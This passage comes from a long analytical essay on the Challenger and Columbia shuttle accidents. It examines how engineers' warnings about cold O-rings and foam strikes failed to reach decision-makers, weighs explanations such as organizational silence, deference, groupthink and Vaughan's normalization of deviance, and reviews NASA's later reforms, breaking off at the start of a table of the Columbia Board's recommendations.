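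This standard answers the managers without requiring engineers to prove that a disaster will happen. Engineers have to show only that conditions are outside the tested range and that there is a physical reason the difference matters. Thiokol's engineers showed both. So did the Debris Assessment Team, whose contractor had formally classed the foam strike as "out of family" (outside the expected range or past experience). But an entry in the Mission Evaluation Room's log for 20 January described the debris as similar in size to the piece from STS-112. The Board interpreted this as an early attempt to treat the strike as within past experience. The STS-112 foam had hit a booster, however, so that flight provided no evidence of how well the wing could withstand a strike.

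A tested range is an imperfect guide. Every flight is new in some respect, and someone has to judge which differences matter. Flight 51-C was colder than any flight before it, so by this rule NASA should have wanted more evidence before launching it. The joints on 51-C came back damaged, so conditions inside the range can also be unsafe. A launch at 52°F would have differed little from one at 53°F, but the forecast for Challenger's O-rings was 29°F.

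Mulloy did have some evidence from colder conditions. In two laboratory tests at 30°F, a full-size O-ring in a full-size groove had sealed as the pressure rose from zero to 900 pounds per square inch in 0.6 seconds. This supported his argument that a cold ring could seal before the joint opened. Sally Ride asked whether the tests had used an actual joint, and he said they had not. When Arthur Walker, another Commission member, asked about the putty and the O-ring together, the lowest temperature Mulloy could cite was 40°F, from a ground firing. Walker pointed out that technicians had smoothed the putty before those firings.

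### Was the motor qualified below 40°F?

When McDonald and Mulloy argued at Kennedy about the limit of 40 to 90°F, Mulloy correctly took it to mean the average temperature of the propellant. His superior at Marshall, Stanley Reinartz, read it differently. According to the Commission's chronology, Reinartz said during the teleconference that he thought the motor was qualified from 40 to 90°F.

After the accident, a NASA team working with members of the Commission reviewed the contract and concluded that NASA and Thiokol had both overlooked some of its temperature requirements. The team reported, in an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report, that the specification also required the motor to work in surrounding temperatures of 31 to 99°F and listed this requirement as applying to "vertical flight". For a cold day, it gave a temperature of 25°F where the booster's case met its attachment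 to the external tank. Thiokol said it had taken the 31°F figure to mean the air temperature on the pad before launch. The team also concluded that Thiokol had tested and certified the motor only down to 40°F.

Thiokol offered several kinds of evidence that the joint could handle the cold:

- It had done 280 pressure tests of joints at 65°F, using harder and slightly thinner O-rings to imitate normal ones at 30°F.
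- The rubber met a military standard for use down to minus 30°F. But the standard told users to consider their own application before relying on that figure.
- It had fired a motor on the ground when the air was at 36°F.

Air temperature was the wrong basis for comparing the ground firing with Challenger's launch, just as propellant temperature had been. The ground firing took place in 36°F air, and the Presidential Commission reported the same air temperature about 1,000 feet from Challenger's pad at launch. But the calculated O-ring temperatures in Thiokol's ground firings never went below 40°F, while Challenger's O-rings were much colder after a freezing night outside.

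Mulloy was right about the wording of the 40°F limit, but this barely supported his case. The contract required Thiokol to build a motor that worked at 31°F. It was not evidence that Thiokol had done so, and nobody had run the tests that might have provided that evidence. A manager who required proof of safety would have had to stop the launch because those tests were missing, whatever he thought of Boisjoly's photographs or the 53°F limit.

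A 40°F limit on O-ring temperature would also have partly addressed Mulloy's worry about waiting until April, because it would have ruled out fewer winter days than a 53°F limit. It would still have prevented Challenger's launch that morning.

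## Why did objections stop before they reached the people who could act?

Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, the officials at Levels I and II who could have stopped Challenger's launch, never had to decide who had the burden of proof. Both told the Rogers Commission that they had not known Thiokol objected. Launch director Gene Thomas and the director of the Kennedy Space Center said the same. In 2003, Linda Ham said she had not known that the Debris Assessment Team wanted pictures.

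In *Organizational Silence* (2000), the management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken used that term for one possible cause, a shared pattern in which employees hold back what they know about problems. They argued that employees come to believe speaking up is futile, dangerous, or both, and traced these beliefs to managers who dislike bad news and assume that they know best. They proposed this theory but did not test it.

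Some warnings at NASA were lost because people kept their concerns to themselves, others because people voiced concerns without effect, and others because managers heard a concern but did not pass it on. These failures need different remedies. Encouraging engineers to speak up would have done little to help Roger Boisjoly, who had been arguing against the Challenger launch all evening.

### People who did not speak

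When Stanley Reinartz asked the teleconference whether anyone disagreed with Thiokol's new recommendation, at least three people with doubts kept quiet. They were Boisjoly, Ben Powers at Marshall, and Allan McDonald, who was in the room with Reinartz.

Boisjoly thought the decision belonged to his managers. Reinartz had asked his question of everyone on the call at once. If he had asked Boisjoly by name whether he now agreed, the answer might have stopped the launch. George Hardy later said he would not have accepted the fax if he had known the engineers were still opposed.

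Doubters may also have stayed silent because they assumed that the managers already knew the objection. Everyone on the teleconference had heard Robert Lund advise against launching. *The Voice Bystander Effect* (Insiya Hussain and colleagues, 2019), which combined a workplace survey with experiments, found that people were less likely to take information to a manager if they thought their colleagues had it too. However, no witness gave this as a reason for staying silent.

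On 22 January, during Columbia's flight, Rodney Rocha learned that the orbiter office was not asking for outside pictures. He phoned Paul Shack, the shuttle engineering manager, to ask whether Johnson's director of engineering knew about the request. He then wrote an e-mail calling the decision "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)". He warned that severe tile damage in the worst place could present "potentially grave hazards". He cited the NASA safety posters that read, "If it's not safe, say so", and added that it was that serious.

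Rocha printed the e-mail and showed it to a colleague but never sent it. He told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that he did not want to jump the chain of command. He had already raised the matter with Shack and would defer to the managers' judgment.

The next day, his team discussed adding a slide about the need for pictures to its Friday briefing. Many members still thought the request was valid and wanted the managers to hear it, but the team eventually dropped the idea. If the slide had been included, Don McCormack, who ran the Mission Evaluation Room, would have seen the request. He might not have passed it on, since he did not show the team's charts at the Mission Management Team meeting an hour after the briefing, but he would have known he was leaving it out.

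Engineers outside the team also shared their worries with only a few colleagues. On 27 January Carlisle Campbell, who was responsible for landing gear at Johnson, asked Bob Daugherty, a specialist at NASA's Langley Research Center, what might happen if heat damaged the wheel well. They wanted to simulate a landing with two flat tires. The Mission Management Team had not asked for this work, and astronauts were using the simulator, so the two men arranged to run the simulation after hours.

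The simulations showed that the crew could survive such a landing, but that the malfunction would be very serious. Daugherty sent his favorable results to a wide group at Johnson and the worst ones only to his own managers and a few engineers. On 28 January he asked Campbell whether people were just "crossing their fingers and hoping for the best". None of the simulation results reached the Mission Management Team. They would not have revealed the real danger, because these engineers were worried about the landing and did not expect Columbia to break up before it, but managers could still have learned from them that specialists elsewhere in NASA did not consider the matter closed.

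### People who spoke and got nowhere

Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson kept arguing during Thiokol's private caucus until they concluded that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason's testimony suggests that the managers did take in the argument. He could repeat it accurately, and Joseph Kilminster put most of it in his fax, including the point that cold slowed the seals. But Kilminster did not write that the engineers who had made the argument still opposed the launch, so people reading the fax would not have learned from it that Thiokol was divided.

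McDonald's objections at Kennedy went a little further. His three reasons for cancelling the launch were the heavy seas, the ice and the O-rings. According to the Commission's chronology, Reinartz and Lawrence Mulloy discussed the seas and, briefly, the ice with Aldrich that night, but apparently not the O-rings.

In 2003 managers responded to the requests for pictures mainly by asking who had made them. After Ham had the requests cancelled, a NASA liaison officer wrote to thank US Strategic Command for its quick response and to ask its staff to confirm future requests through official channels before spending any resources. He wanted to avoid stirring people up over problems that NASA had not "fully vetted".

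Shuttle managers said after the Columbia accident that engineers with a safety concern had a duty to report it. The Board wrote that leaders had at least as great a duty to make it possible for engineers to do so, and that managers had missed the engineers' concerns partly by "not asking or listening". According to the Board's chapter on organizational causes, people at Mission Management Team meetings felt pressure to stay quiet unless the subject was their own specialty, and to be brief even then. On 24 January, Ham asked for questions only after repeating the conclusion that there was no danger. The Board thought a leader who hears everyone agree should argue the opposite case.

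Boisjoly, Thompson and Rocha stopped objecting only after they had tried to raise their concerns. This fits Morrison and Milliken's idea that people stop speaking up when they expect it to be useless, though these engineers came to expect this within hours or days.

### Managers who did not pass the concern on

During the first call on 27 January, Judson Lovingood, Reinartz's deputy, suggested including William Lucas, the director of Marshall, and James Kingsbury, its head of science and engineering, in the second call. He also wanted to plan to take the matter to Levels II and I. He later phoned Reinartz and told him to alert Aldrich. Reinartz visited Lucas and Kingsbury at their motel, but he did not recall mentioning either suggestion to them.

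| Time | Who spoke to whom | What they discussed |
|---|---|---|
| About 7 p.m., 27 January | Reinartz and Mulloy to Lucas and Kingsbury | Thiokol's concern about the seals, and the planned call |
| About 11:30 p.m. | Mulloy and Reinartz to Aldrich | The recovery ships and the ice |
| About 5 a.m., 28 January | Mulloy and Reinartz to Lucas | Thiokol's concern, which they said was resolved; Lucas saw the fax |
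| About 8 a.m. | Lovingood to Jack Lee, Marshall's deputy director | Thiokol's first advice not to launch, and its reversal |
| About 9 a.m. | Mission Management Team meeting | The ice, and apparently nothing about the O-rings |

Robert Hotz, a member of the Commission, asked Reinartz whether he was the person who had decided not to take the matter to Level II. "That is correct, sir," Reinartz said.

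Mulloy defended the decision by calling the O-rings "a Level III issue" that his project had resolved. He said the launch would not break any of the Launch Commit Criteria and, in his judgment, did not need a waiver. Project managers worked on many problems that they never mentioned to Aldrich or Moore. General Donald Kutyna replied that if he had just spent two hours arguing with Boeing about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot. Mulloy said he had told Lucas. But Lucas was not in the launch approval chain, which ran from Mulloy through Reinartz and Aldrich to Moore.

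Lucas spoke to Moore and Aldrich before the launch but did not mention the O-rings. He told the Commission, "That is not the reporting channel," and explained that Reinartz reported directly to Aldrich. He also thought there was nothing left to report, since Reinartz had described Thiokol and Marshall as unanimous.

The Commission concluded that the launch would have been "highly unlikely" if the decision-makers had known all the facts. Lucas's testimony gives some reason to doubt this. By 5 a.m. he had learned that some people at Thiokol had at first advised against launching below 53°F, but he was not worried because he had seen Kilminster's signed recommendation to launch. Aldrich and Moore might have reacted the same way to the same summary. Lucas said he would have objected if he had known that almost all the engineers were against the launch. To change the outcome, somebody would probably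 have had to tell Aldrich that Thiokol's engineers had not changed their minds. Reinartz and Mulloy said nobody had told them this, but they did know that McDonald, Thiokol's senior man at the launch site, would have cancelled the launch.

Aldrich described other times when information about the O-rings had bypassed his office. In the summer of 1985, Marshall and NASA headquarters reviewed the problem together without involving him. Marshall ordered new motor casings to test changes to the joint, but headquarters paid for them directly, so he did not see the order. The booster project also had not classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly in its reports to Level II.

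The Commission criticized managers at Marshall for tending to contain serious problems and solve them internally. That criticism is fair, but it does not explain every item on Aldrich's list. Headquarters staff knew about the O-ring problem in August 1985, and they did not tell the program manager either.

### The safety offices

NASA's safety staff were supposed to catch problems that project managers had missed or played down. Yet the Rogers Commission heard many hours of testimony before its members realized that no witness had mentioned the safety staff. The commission titled its chapter on the subject *The Silent Safety Program*. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference, and none sat on the Mission Management Team.

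NASA's safety offices were small, and some reported to the people whose work they were supposed to check. The agency's chief engineer was responsible for safety, reliability and quality across NASA, with a staff of 20. One staff member spent a quarter of his time on this work for the shuttle, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, the director of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of the shuttle hardware. Marshall's safety staff shrank while the number of flights grew.

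Level II had also given up most of its information about problems in the projects. Until 1983, Level III had to report to Level II all problems with flight-critical hardware, including trends. A change that year limited this requirement to problems with hardware that several projects shared or with the connections between their parts. Johnson's own director of safety had proposed the change, and he explained in 1986 that it was an attempt to streamline reporting once the shuttle had become "operational". In 1984 and 1985 Marshall still produced a monthly list of open problems, but the only copy it sent to Johnson went to an engineer in flight control. Neither Aldrich's office nor Johnson's safety directorate received it.

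The safety staff did little or no analysis of trends in the O-ring damage. Wiley Bunn, who ran reliability and quality assurance at Marshall, told the Commission that his people had the data and needed only to assemble it properly. "Had we done that, the data just jumps off the page at you," he said, though by then he knew what to look for.

By 2003, safety representatives were attending the meetings of the Debris Assessment Team, the Mission Evaluation Room and the Mission Management Team, but the Board found them "largely silent". On 28 January, one safety contractor asked whether any safety staff had taken part in the decision that the foam strike was harmless. The contractor was told that one had and that he agreed with the analysis, and nobody inquired further.

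On 22 January Mike Card, a safety manager at headquarters, had discussed the possibility of military pictures with two other safety officials. One, at Johnson, said he had been told the strike was "in-family", although the contractor had classed it as out of family. The other, Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, said he would defer to the shuttle's managers.

The Board blamed the safety offices' dependence on the shuttle program, which paid for much of their work and so was in effect buying its own oversight. The safety staff also could not do their own detailed analyses, so in meetings they had to either accept the engineers' results or argue against people who nearly always had more data.

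O'Connor's record supports this explanation better than it supports timidity. Three months earlier, he had challenged the tank project's claim that foam was not a safety issue, but the only result was a change of label. He had the rank and the willingness to object to a weak argument, but no test results to put in its place. He needed no test results to ask for pictures, though, so the lack of resources does not fully excuse his conduct on 22 January.

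### What happened to Boisjoly and McDonald

At the Commission's closed hearing on 10 February 1986, McDonald heard a NASA manager say that Thiokol had raised concerns but had recommended launching. Without being asked, he spoke up from the audience to say that the company had first recommended not launching below 53°F. Boisjoly testified later that month.

Thiokol then took some responsibilities away from both men. When the Commission learned of this in May, Rogers rebuked the company's executives. Representative Edward Markey introduced a resolution that threatened to bar Thiokol from future NASA contracts for how it had treated employees who spoke freely. Thiokol gave McDonald his position back, promoted him to vice president and put him in charge of redesigning the booster joints.

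Some of Boisjoly's colleagues at Thiokol shunned him, and he suffered from depression and post-traumatic stress. He went on leave in 1986 and never returned. He sued the company, and a federal court dismissed the case in 1988. That same year, the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its award for scientific freedom and responsibility. He later lectured on engineering ethics.

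McDonald and Boisjoly got into trouble at Thiokol for what they told investigators. There is no sign that the company punished either of them for arguing against the launch in January, so their treatment cannot explain why people were quiet on the call. Other engineers could see from it that they might be punished for telling outsiders about a dispute, and that McDonald needed help from Congress to get his job back.

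### Fear, deference, groupthink and reporting rules

The evidence that fear kept engineers quiet is stronger in the Columbia record than in the Challenger one. Members of the Debris Assessment Team told the Board that their peers and managers might have singled them out for ridicule if they had pressed their views. This is a common worry. Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 34 recalled at least one time they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. They most often cited fear of making a bad impression, followed by fear of damaging a relationship. A quarter said speaking up would have been futile. The sample was small and not random, but the answers resemble what the engineers told the Board.

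Boisjoly and McDonald, by contrast, argued with people far senior to them, and neither said that he had held back out of fear.

Deference explains more about why the objections stopped. Boisjoly deferred to his managers' right to decide, and Rocha deferred to the chain of command. In an experiment by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues (1966), a stranger who said he was a doctor phoned 22 hospital nurses and told them to give a patient double the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. All but one were about to give it when the researchers stopped them. Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson (1977) repeated the experiment with a drug the nurses knew, and let them consult other people. Only 2 of 18 were ready to obey. Because the second experiment changed both the drug and the nurses' chance to consult others, we cannot tell which change mattered. Both experiments also tested obedience to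 an order, which is only part of what a dissenting engineer faces.

But some of the people who deferred at NASA were senior. O'Connor was the agency's top safety official, and Lucas ran the center where Reinartz worked. Each left the decision to whoever was formally responsible for it, even though senior people like them could most easily have intervened.

In the 1970s, the psychologist Irving Janis used the word "groupthink" to describe how members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they stop examining the alternatives. Gregory Moorhead, Richard Ference and Chris Neck applied the idea to Challenger in *Group Decision Fiascoes Continue* (1991), and added time pressure and leadership style as factors that make groupthink more likely. Some signs of it appeared before the launch, when Reinartz took silence for agreement and four vice presidents at Thiokol decided the company's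 launch recommendation among themselves.

Groupthink is a weak explanation of the Challenger teleconference as a whole, because the participants came from two organizations and disagreed openly for about two hours. It fits Columbia's Mission Management Team in January 2003 better, because the team's members started from a shared belief that foam was harmless and asked no technical questions. But the people with doubts were mostly outside the team, so groupthink does not explain why their doubts failed to reach it.

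Reporting rules gave people a reason to think they did not have to pass on what they knew. The clearest case is the ice team, which did not report the very low temperatures on Challenger's boosters because no launch criterion covered them. Its leader, Charles Stevenson, was not suppressing an opinion about the O-rings and had no superior to fear. He told the Commission at its hearing on 27 February 1986 that his team was in contact with the control room while it worked on the pad, and that the test director sometimes asked about conditions there.

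The rules are a weaker explanation for why Reinartz and Mulloy didn't tell Aldrich about the O-ring concerns. The Launch Commit Criteria required Mulloy to discuss the weather at sea with Aldrich, but no rule stopped him from also mentioning the O-rings. Lovingood, who worked under the same rules, thought Aldrich should know about them.

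## Did managers break the rules or follow them?

Mulloy and Reinartz maintained that they had broken no rule by keeping the O-ring dispute from Aldrich. *The Challenger Accident* reports that Aldrich accepted that they had not violated any "formal documentation" but wished they had told him anyway. However, he also testified that projects were clearly required to bring critical problems to him and, through him, to Level I.

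The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) concluded that Reinartz "may have violated" NASA's policy on Flight Readiness Reviews by not reporting the teleconference to Moore. The Committee also found that managers at different levels disagreed about what a launch constraint was and how to impose or waive one. Because the rules were so unclear, nobody can say exactly how many the managers broke. The clearest breach was Marshall's failure to tell Level II about the constraint on the O-rings. Otherwise, both the Committee and the Rogers Commission found that the formal reviews for Challenger had followed the written procedure, so rule-breaking explains little of why the warnings failed.

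### Missing information or bad judgment?

The Rogers Commission blamed a flawed decision process in which managers at Marshall kept serious problems to themselves. Mulloy disputed this. When Rogers asked him whom he had told about the O-ring damage, he answered, "Everyone, sir." But the Commission found it "disturbing" that the readiness review for Challenger did not mention the damage.

The House Committee held ten hearings with 60 witnesses and had direct access to the Commission's database, so the two bodies drew different conclusions from much of the same evidence. The Committee thought the underlying problem was "poor technical decision-making over a period of several years" by top people at NASA and its contractors, rather than communication. Information about the joint had reached every level of shuttle management, yet no one suggested grounding the fleet, and NASA settled on a 27-month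 program to fix the joint. The Committee even thought NASA was circulating too much information, with little indication of what was important.

The August 1985 briefing at headquarters is a good test of this disagreement. If communication was the main failure, managers who received the information should have acted on it. Level I managers learned about the damage and the unreliable secondary seal, and the shuttle kept flying, which favors the Committee's explanation. However, the briefing left out the effect of cold, which mattered most the following January. Thiokol had drafted a sentence saying that low temperatures made the sealing problem worse, and *The Challenger Accident* reports that Marshall "evidently told Thiokol to delete" it. The Committee's explanation therefore fits the years of flying with a damaged joint better than the Commission's does, but not the handling of the risk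 from cold.

The Commission and the Committee also disagreed about the ice on the launch pad. The Commission called Rockwell's advice ambiguous, but the Committee found that Rockwell had "properly conveyed" that it could not predict what the ice would do, and that Aldrich's decision to launch was not prudent. Analysis after the flight indicated that ice had traveled far enough to hit the shuttle, contrary to NASA's calculations. The Committee is more convincing here, because a manager who hears that a contractor cannot assure safety has the information he needs.

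The Committee was not neutral, because Congress had approved the shuttle's budgets and supported the goal of cheap, frequent flights. The Committee admitted that Congress had helped create the pressure on NASA.

### Marshall's defense

Marshall's official historians, in *The Challenger Accident*, reject the Commission's explanation more completely. They argue that the Commission dismissed what Marshall's engineers and managers said, and that investigators "tended to read history backwards" by ignoring years of good test results. They concede that managers left bad news out of the reviews, but argue that this came from confidence in the joint "rather than from some conspiracy to cover up problems".

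Reinartz and Mulloy's confidence may explain why they did not think the dispute was urgent, but not why they told Lucas, the head of their own center, and not Aldrich, who worked at Johnson. Cecil Houston, Marshall's resident manager at Kennedy, told investigators that the two men "didn't want to mention" it to someone from Johnson. He described a feeling of "them" and "us" between the centers. He thought they should have told Aldrich, and said "we had always done it before". The historians report this testimony, although it supports the Commission's view of Marshall more than their own.

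### Vaughan's three-part explanation

Diane Vaughan, the sociologist who coined the term "normalization of deviance", at first expected to find misconduct. She told Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the Commission's report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind". Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* explains sociologists' "amoral calculator" model of such people, which attributes business misconduct to individuals who weigh the likely penalties for breaking a rule against the gains.

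Vaughan changed her mind after reading the Commission's documents in the National Archives. She concluded that the commissioners had not understood the technical language of NASA's managers, and that NASA had consistently followed a clear decision process. In a later account of her research, she wrote that the accident "resulted from mistake, not misconduct". Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) explains the mistake in three parts.

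Normalization of deviance is the best-known idea in Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, and at NASA the deviance was in the hardware. The booster joint did not behave as its designers had predicted, and the people responsible for it used the approved procedures to decide what to do. People often take the term to mean instead that workers get used to breaking rules. SuperSummary's study guide to the book, for example, describes people setting aside rules that they consider stupid or cumbersome.

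In this account, engineers found unexpected damage, studied it, and either made a small fix or decided that the joint could tolerate it. A Flight Readiness Review then accepted their reasoning, which set a precedent. The next time they found similar damage, they took it as a sign that the joint was working as expected. If worse damage did no harm, they widened the range of damage they considered normal. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which adopted the theory, compared this expanding range to "an elastic waistband". The warning signs were also mixed, because several clean flights might follow one with damage, and engineers expected many faults on every mission.

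The second part of Vaughan's argument, the culture of production, explains why the people involved did not feel they were doing anything wrong. NASA had promised frequent, affordable flights and depended on politicians for its budget. In a passage that SuperSummary quotes, Vaughan wrote that in these conditions compromises between cost, schedule and safety "were normal and non-deviant for managers and engineers alike".

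Thiokol could earn up to 14 percent of its contract's value for saving money and delivering on time, but at most 1 percent for its safety record, according to an analysis by Vaughan that *The Challenger Accident* quotes. The company faced a large penalty if a mission failed but none for damage such as an eroded O-ring. At the time of the Challenger accident, NASA was considering paying Thiokol an incentive fee of $75 million, close to the maximum.

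The third part is structural secrecy, the loss of information because of how an organization is set up. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary on a US government website about patient safety, describes knowledge scattered among separate groups within NASA. Senior managers relied on analysis from engineers far below them, and presenters had to be briefer at each level of review and produce agreement, so details and doubts could disappear even if everyone was honest.

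Vaughan did not think the engineers' habits were enough to cause the accident. In a passage quoted on Goodreads' *The Challenger Launch Decision Quotes*, she wrote that the working group's commitment to its own decisions was "insufficient to explain" the normalization. Production pressure and the poor flow of information allowed the group's beliefs to persist.

The teleconference partly fits this account. NASA had no procedure for reopening a risk assessment the night before a launch, so the participants followed the habits of a Flight Readiness Review, expecting numbers and leaving the final decision to managers. Vaughan, who titled one of her chapters "Conformity and Tragedy", believed that managers mostly followed the rules and that their conformity helped cause the accident.

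### Did the managers know what they were risking?

To decide between Vaughan's theory and the amoral calculator model, we need to know what the managers believed. If they knowingly traded safety for the schedule, they would probably have admitted the danger in private while denying it in reviews. They would also have been willing to fly with other faults they knew were dangerous.

Although the Rogers Commission strongly criticized Thiokol's management and Marshall's project managers, it concluded that neither appeared to think the O-ring damage was a critical risk. NASA also stopped flying when managers thought a fault could destroy a shuttle. The Columbia Board gives wiring faults and cracked parts as examples, and says some of these delays lasted months. Managers who cared only about the schedule would not have accepted such delays.

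Mulloy later described the decisions as a shared error. "We at NASA got into a group-think about this problem," he told a Senate committee. In a 1988 interview, he said that if there had been a fatal error, it was accepting the destruction of a primary O-ring and damage to the secondary on flight 51-B. He had an interest in calling it an error rather than a gamble, but he was also criticizing a decision he had defended to the Commission.

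Vaughan's concept of structural secrecy does not explain why the sentence about temperature was missing from the August briefing. Somebody at Marshall apparently chose to remove it. Marshall's managers did not believe that cold was the cause, so they may have thought they were removing a mistake, but they were also deciding which of the contractor's findings their superiors would see.

The argument that managers made a calculated choice is stronger for Thiokol than for NASA, but the evidence is mixed. In October 1985 Boisjoly complained that his company's managers thought the booster program was "ours for sure and the customer be damned", which doesn't suggest they were desperate to please NASA. But on 26 December NASA announced the terms on which competitors could bid to become a second supplier, so by the night of the teleconference Thiokol's managers had more reason to worry about pleasing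 NASA.

### History as cause

The Board that investigated the loss of Columbia agreed with Vaughan's theory. She testified at a Board hearing in April 2003 and, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), then wrote most of the chapter of the Board's report that compares the accidents, so the Board's agreement is not independent confirmation. In *NASA Revisited* (2006), Vaughan wrote that her theory first began to spread from sociology into public debate through analogy. Sally Ride, who served on both investigations, had spoken of "echoes" of Challenger.

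The chapter "History As Cause" argues that the causes of the accidents began long before the final decisions. The White House and Congress set ambitious goals for NASA but limited its funding. NASA's leaders responded by cutting staff and giving more work to contractors, which weakened the checks on engineering decisions. Each approval of a damaged joint or a foam strike also made the next approval easier. By the time engineers raised the alarm, they were arguing against years of official decisions that these problems were acceptable.

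The Board thought NASA had missed a strong warning before each accident.

| | Challenger | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| The warning | Flight 51-C, January 1985: hot gas reached a secondary O-ring after a very cold launch | STS-112, October 2002: a large piece of foam damaged a booster |
| Why engineers discounted it | The erosion was within past experience, and such cold was unlikely to recur | The damage had no serious consequences, and such a large strike was unlikely to recur |
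| What NASA left undone | It did not obtain good data on temperature and the O-rings | It did not test what such foam would do to a wing |
| What the next crew to die heard | The cold was not a problem | The foam strike was not a problem |

These similarities are striking, but the Board overstated them when it called the two histories "identical". For example, it wrote that NASA had demoted the booster joint from Criticality 1 to 1R before the Challenger accident, but the official rating had stayed at Criticality 1. NASA had therefore formally recognized the joint's danger more clearly than the Board's comparison suggests.

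The Board also objected to Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette, because a player knows he might die, whereas NASA's managers thought each flight was safe. This fairly describes what they believed, but Feynman's criticism of arguing from past success applies equally to sincere people.

### What Columbia's managers knew

The two groups of managers did not have the same warnings, which is a more serious objection to treating the accidents as one pattern. Before Challenger, engineers had written increasingly alarmed memos, and the contractor had advised against the launch. The Board found no similar record of growing concern about foam before Columbia. Columbia's managers heard from engineers who were uncertain but reported that their analysis showed no danger to the flight.

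Challenger's managers are easier to blame in one respect, because they heard the engineers' objection and argued against it. But Columbia's managers had days rather than hours to investigate, and they had the example of Challenger. They were also partly responsible for their own ignorance, since Ham had stopped the attempt to get pictures.

Vaughan's emphasis on conformity also fits Columbia less well. Robert Thompson, who ran the shuttle program from 1970 to 1981, told a Columbia Accident Investigation Board hearing that only the program manager, not the manager of the tank project, could accept foam loss, because it violated a requirement for the whole shuttle. NASA did meet this standard after STS-112, because the program manager chaired the meeting that considered the foam loss.

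During Columbia's flight, managers skipped required meetings and gave the Debris Assessment Team no formal status, while expecting engineers to use the proper channels. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that management operated "outside the rules even as it held its engineers to a stifling protocol". Conformity explains why the engineers deferred, but not why their managers felt free to ignore procedure.

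### Does a structural explanation excuse individuals?

Vaughan argues in her book that mistakes in organizations are "socially organized and systematically produced", but the chapter she wrote for the Board says that "individuals always must assume responsibility for their actions". The chapter looks beyond individuals because, if NASA replaced its managers but left the budget, the schedule and the weak safety offices as they were, the new managers would face the same pressures. A note to the chapter adds that removing people can give the false impression that an organization has solved its problems.

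McDonald and Boisjoly put more weight on what people did that night. McDonald told the Commission that he felt the reversed burden of proof "was pressure." Boisjoly called the teleconference "a meeting where the determination was to launch". Both men had worked in the same system as the managers and had gone along with earlier flights despite the O-ring damage, but they opposed launching in the cold. Lovingood, a Marshall manager, thought that Aldrich should know about the dispute. These men's responses show that the culture made the decision to launch more likely but not inevitable.

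The structure made it easier for people to think someone else was responsible. John McCarty, the Marshall supervisor who heard Ben Powers's objection but did not pass it on to Hardy, later said that Powers could have spoken for himself. Powers said that "you don't override your chain of command". On the morning of the launch, he told a colleague that the astronauts had no better than a fifty-fifty chance. The Board similarly criticized Flight Readiness Reviews, arguing that when everyone responsible signs, no one is really accountable.

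This is an ethical problem as well as a management one. *Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger Disaster* (Russell Boisjoly and colleagues, 1989) treats responsibility as the central issue in the case and asks whether existing ethical theories can deal with modern technology and new kinds of organization.

Chris Kraft, a former director of the Johnson Space Center, had a simpler standard. "You never fly with a known problem," he said in 1991, and he called it "a cardinal sin" to keep flying after gas had burned one ring and scorched its backup. His rule is much more reasonable for that case, in which a seal had failed and its only backup was damaged, than for every known problem. Every flight had known problems, so applying the rule literally would have grounded the shuttle permanently. Mulloy's own verdict in 1988 was close to Kraft's.

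Vaughan's contrast between mistake and misconduct leaves out negligence. A manager can honestly believe that a flight is safe, break no rule, and still be at fault for not checking when he has good reason to. By that standard, Mulloy deserves more blame than Moore, because he knew about the failed seal on 51-B, the launch constraint and Thiokol's objection, while Moore did not know about the constraint or the objection. Ham did not know how much danger Columbia was in, but she could have asked the Debris Assessment Team.

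## What did NASA change, and did the changes last?

After losing Challenger, NASA did not fly another shuttle for 32 months while Thiokol redesigned the booster joint. Thiokol added a third O-ring, heaters to keep the rings warm, and a metal lip that kept the joint from bending open. It also replaced the putty with insulation that sealed better. The boosters caused no accident on the 110 shuttle flights that followed.

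NASA also reorganized the shuttle program. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), NASA moved control of the shuttle from Johnson to headquarters to prevent the communication failures that had contributed to the Challenger accident. It also appointed new directors at Johnson, Marshall and Kennedy. The Rogers Commission had wanted more astronauts in management, and when flights resumed in September 1988, Richard Truly, a former shuttle commander, was in charge of space flight.

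The Commission had asked for a headquarters safety office with "direct authority" over safety work throughout the agency. NASA created the office without giving it that authority. Each center kept its own safety staff, who reported to the center's director, so the old conflict of interest remained.

### How the reforms wore away

Truly said that NASA would always have to treat the shuttle "like an R&D test program". The agency stopped describing the shuttle as operational like an airliner, but managers kept planning as if it would be ready on or near whatever date they chose.

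The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed the decline mainly on money. After the Cold War ended, NASA could no longer win budget increases by pointing to Soviet competition, but it did not reduce its plans. The shuttle program lost 40 percent of its purchasing power in about a decade, and NASA repeatedly took money from it to cover overruns on the space station. Managers cut staff and handed some safety oversight to contractors.

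In 1996 NASA moved control of the shuttle program back to Johnson Space Center. Bryan O'Connor, who was directing the program from headquarters, argued that this restored the arrangement from before Challenger. He resigned when he lost the argument, and later returned to NASA as head of safety.

Putting astronauts in management did not guarantee more cautious managers. William Readdy, a former astronaut and senior space flight official, testified in September 2001 that NASA had cut the shuttle's risk "by more than a factor of five". In January 2003, he gave pictures of Columbia's wing a low priority.

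The budget cuts explain why the safety offices were weak in 2003 better than they explain why NASA tolerated foam loss, which it was already doing by 1990, before most of the cuts. More money would have paid for tests and independent analysts, but someone would still have had to decide that foam was worth testing.

### What the Board recommended in 2003

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected NASA to be careful for a while after the accident and then to relax. It wrote in *A Look Ahead* (2003) that the energy produced by the accident "will inevitably dissipate over time". The Board therefore recommended changing who held certain powers, so that safety would depend less on people staying alert.

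| Recommendation | How it was meant to work | What might have gone differently for Columbia |
|---|---|---|
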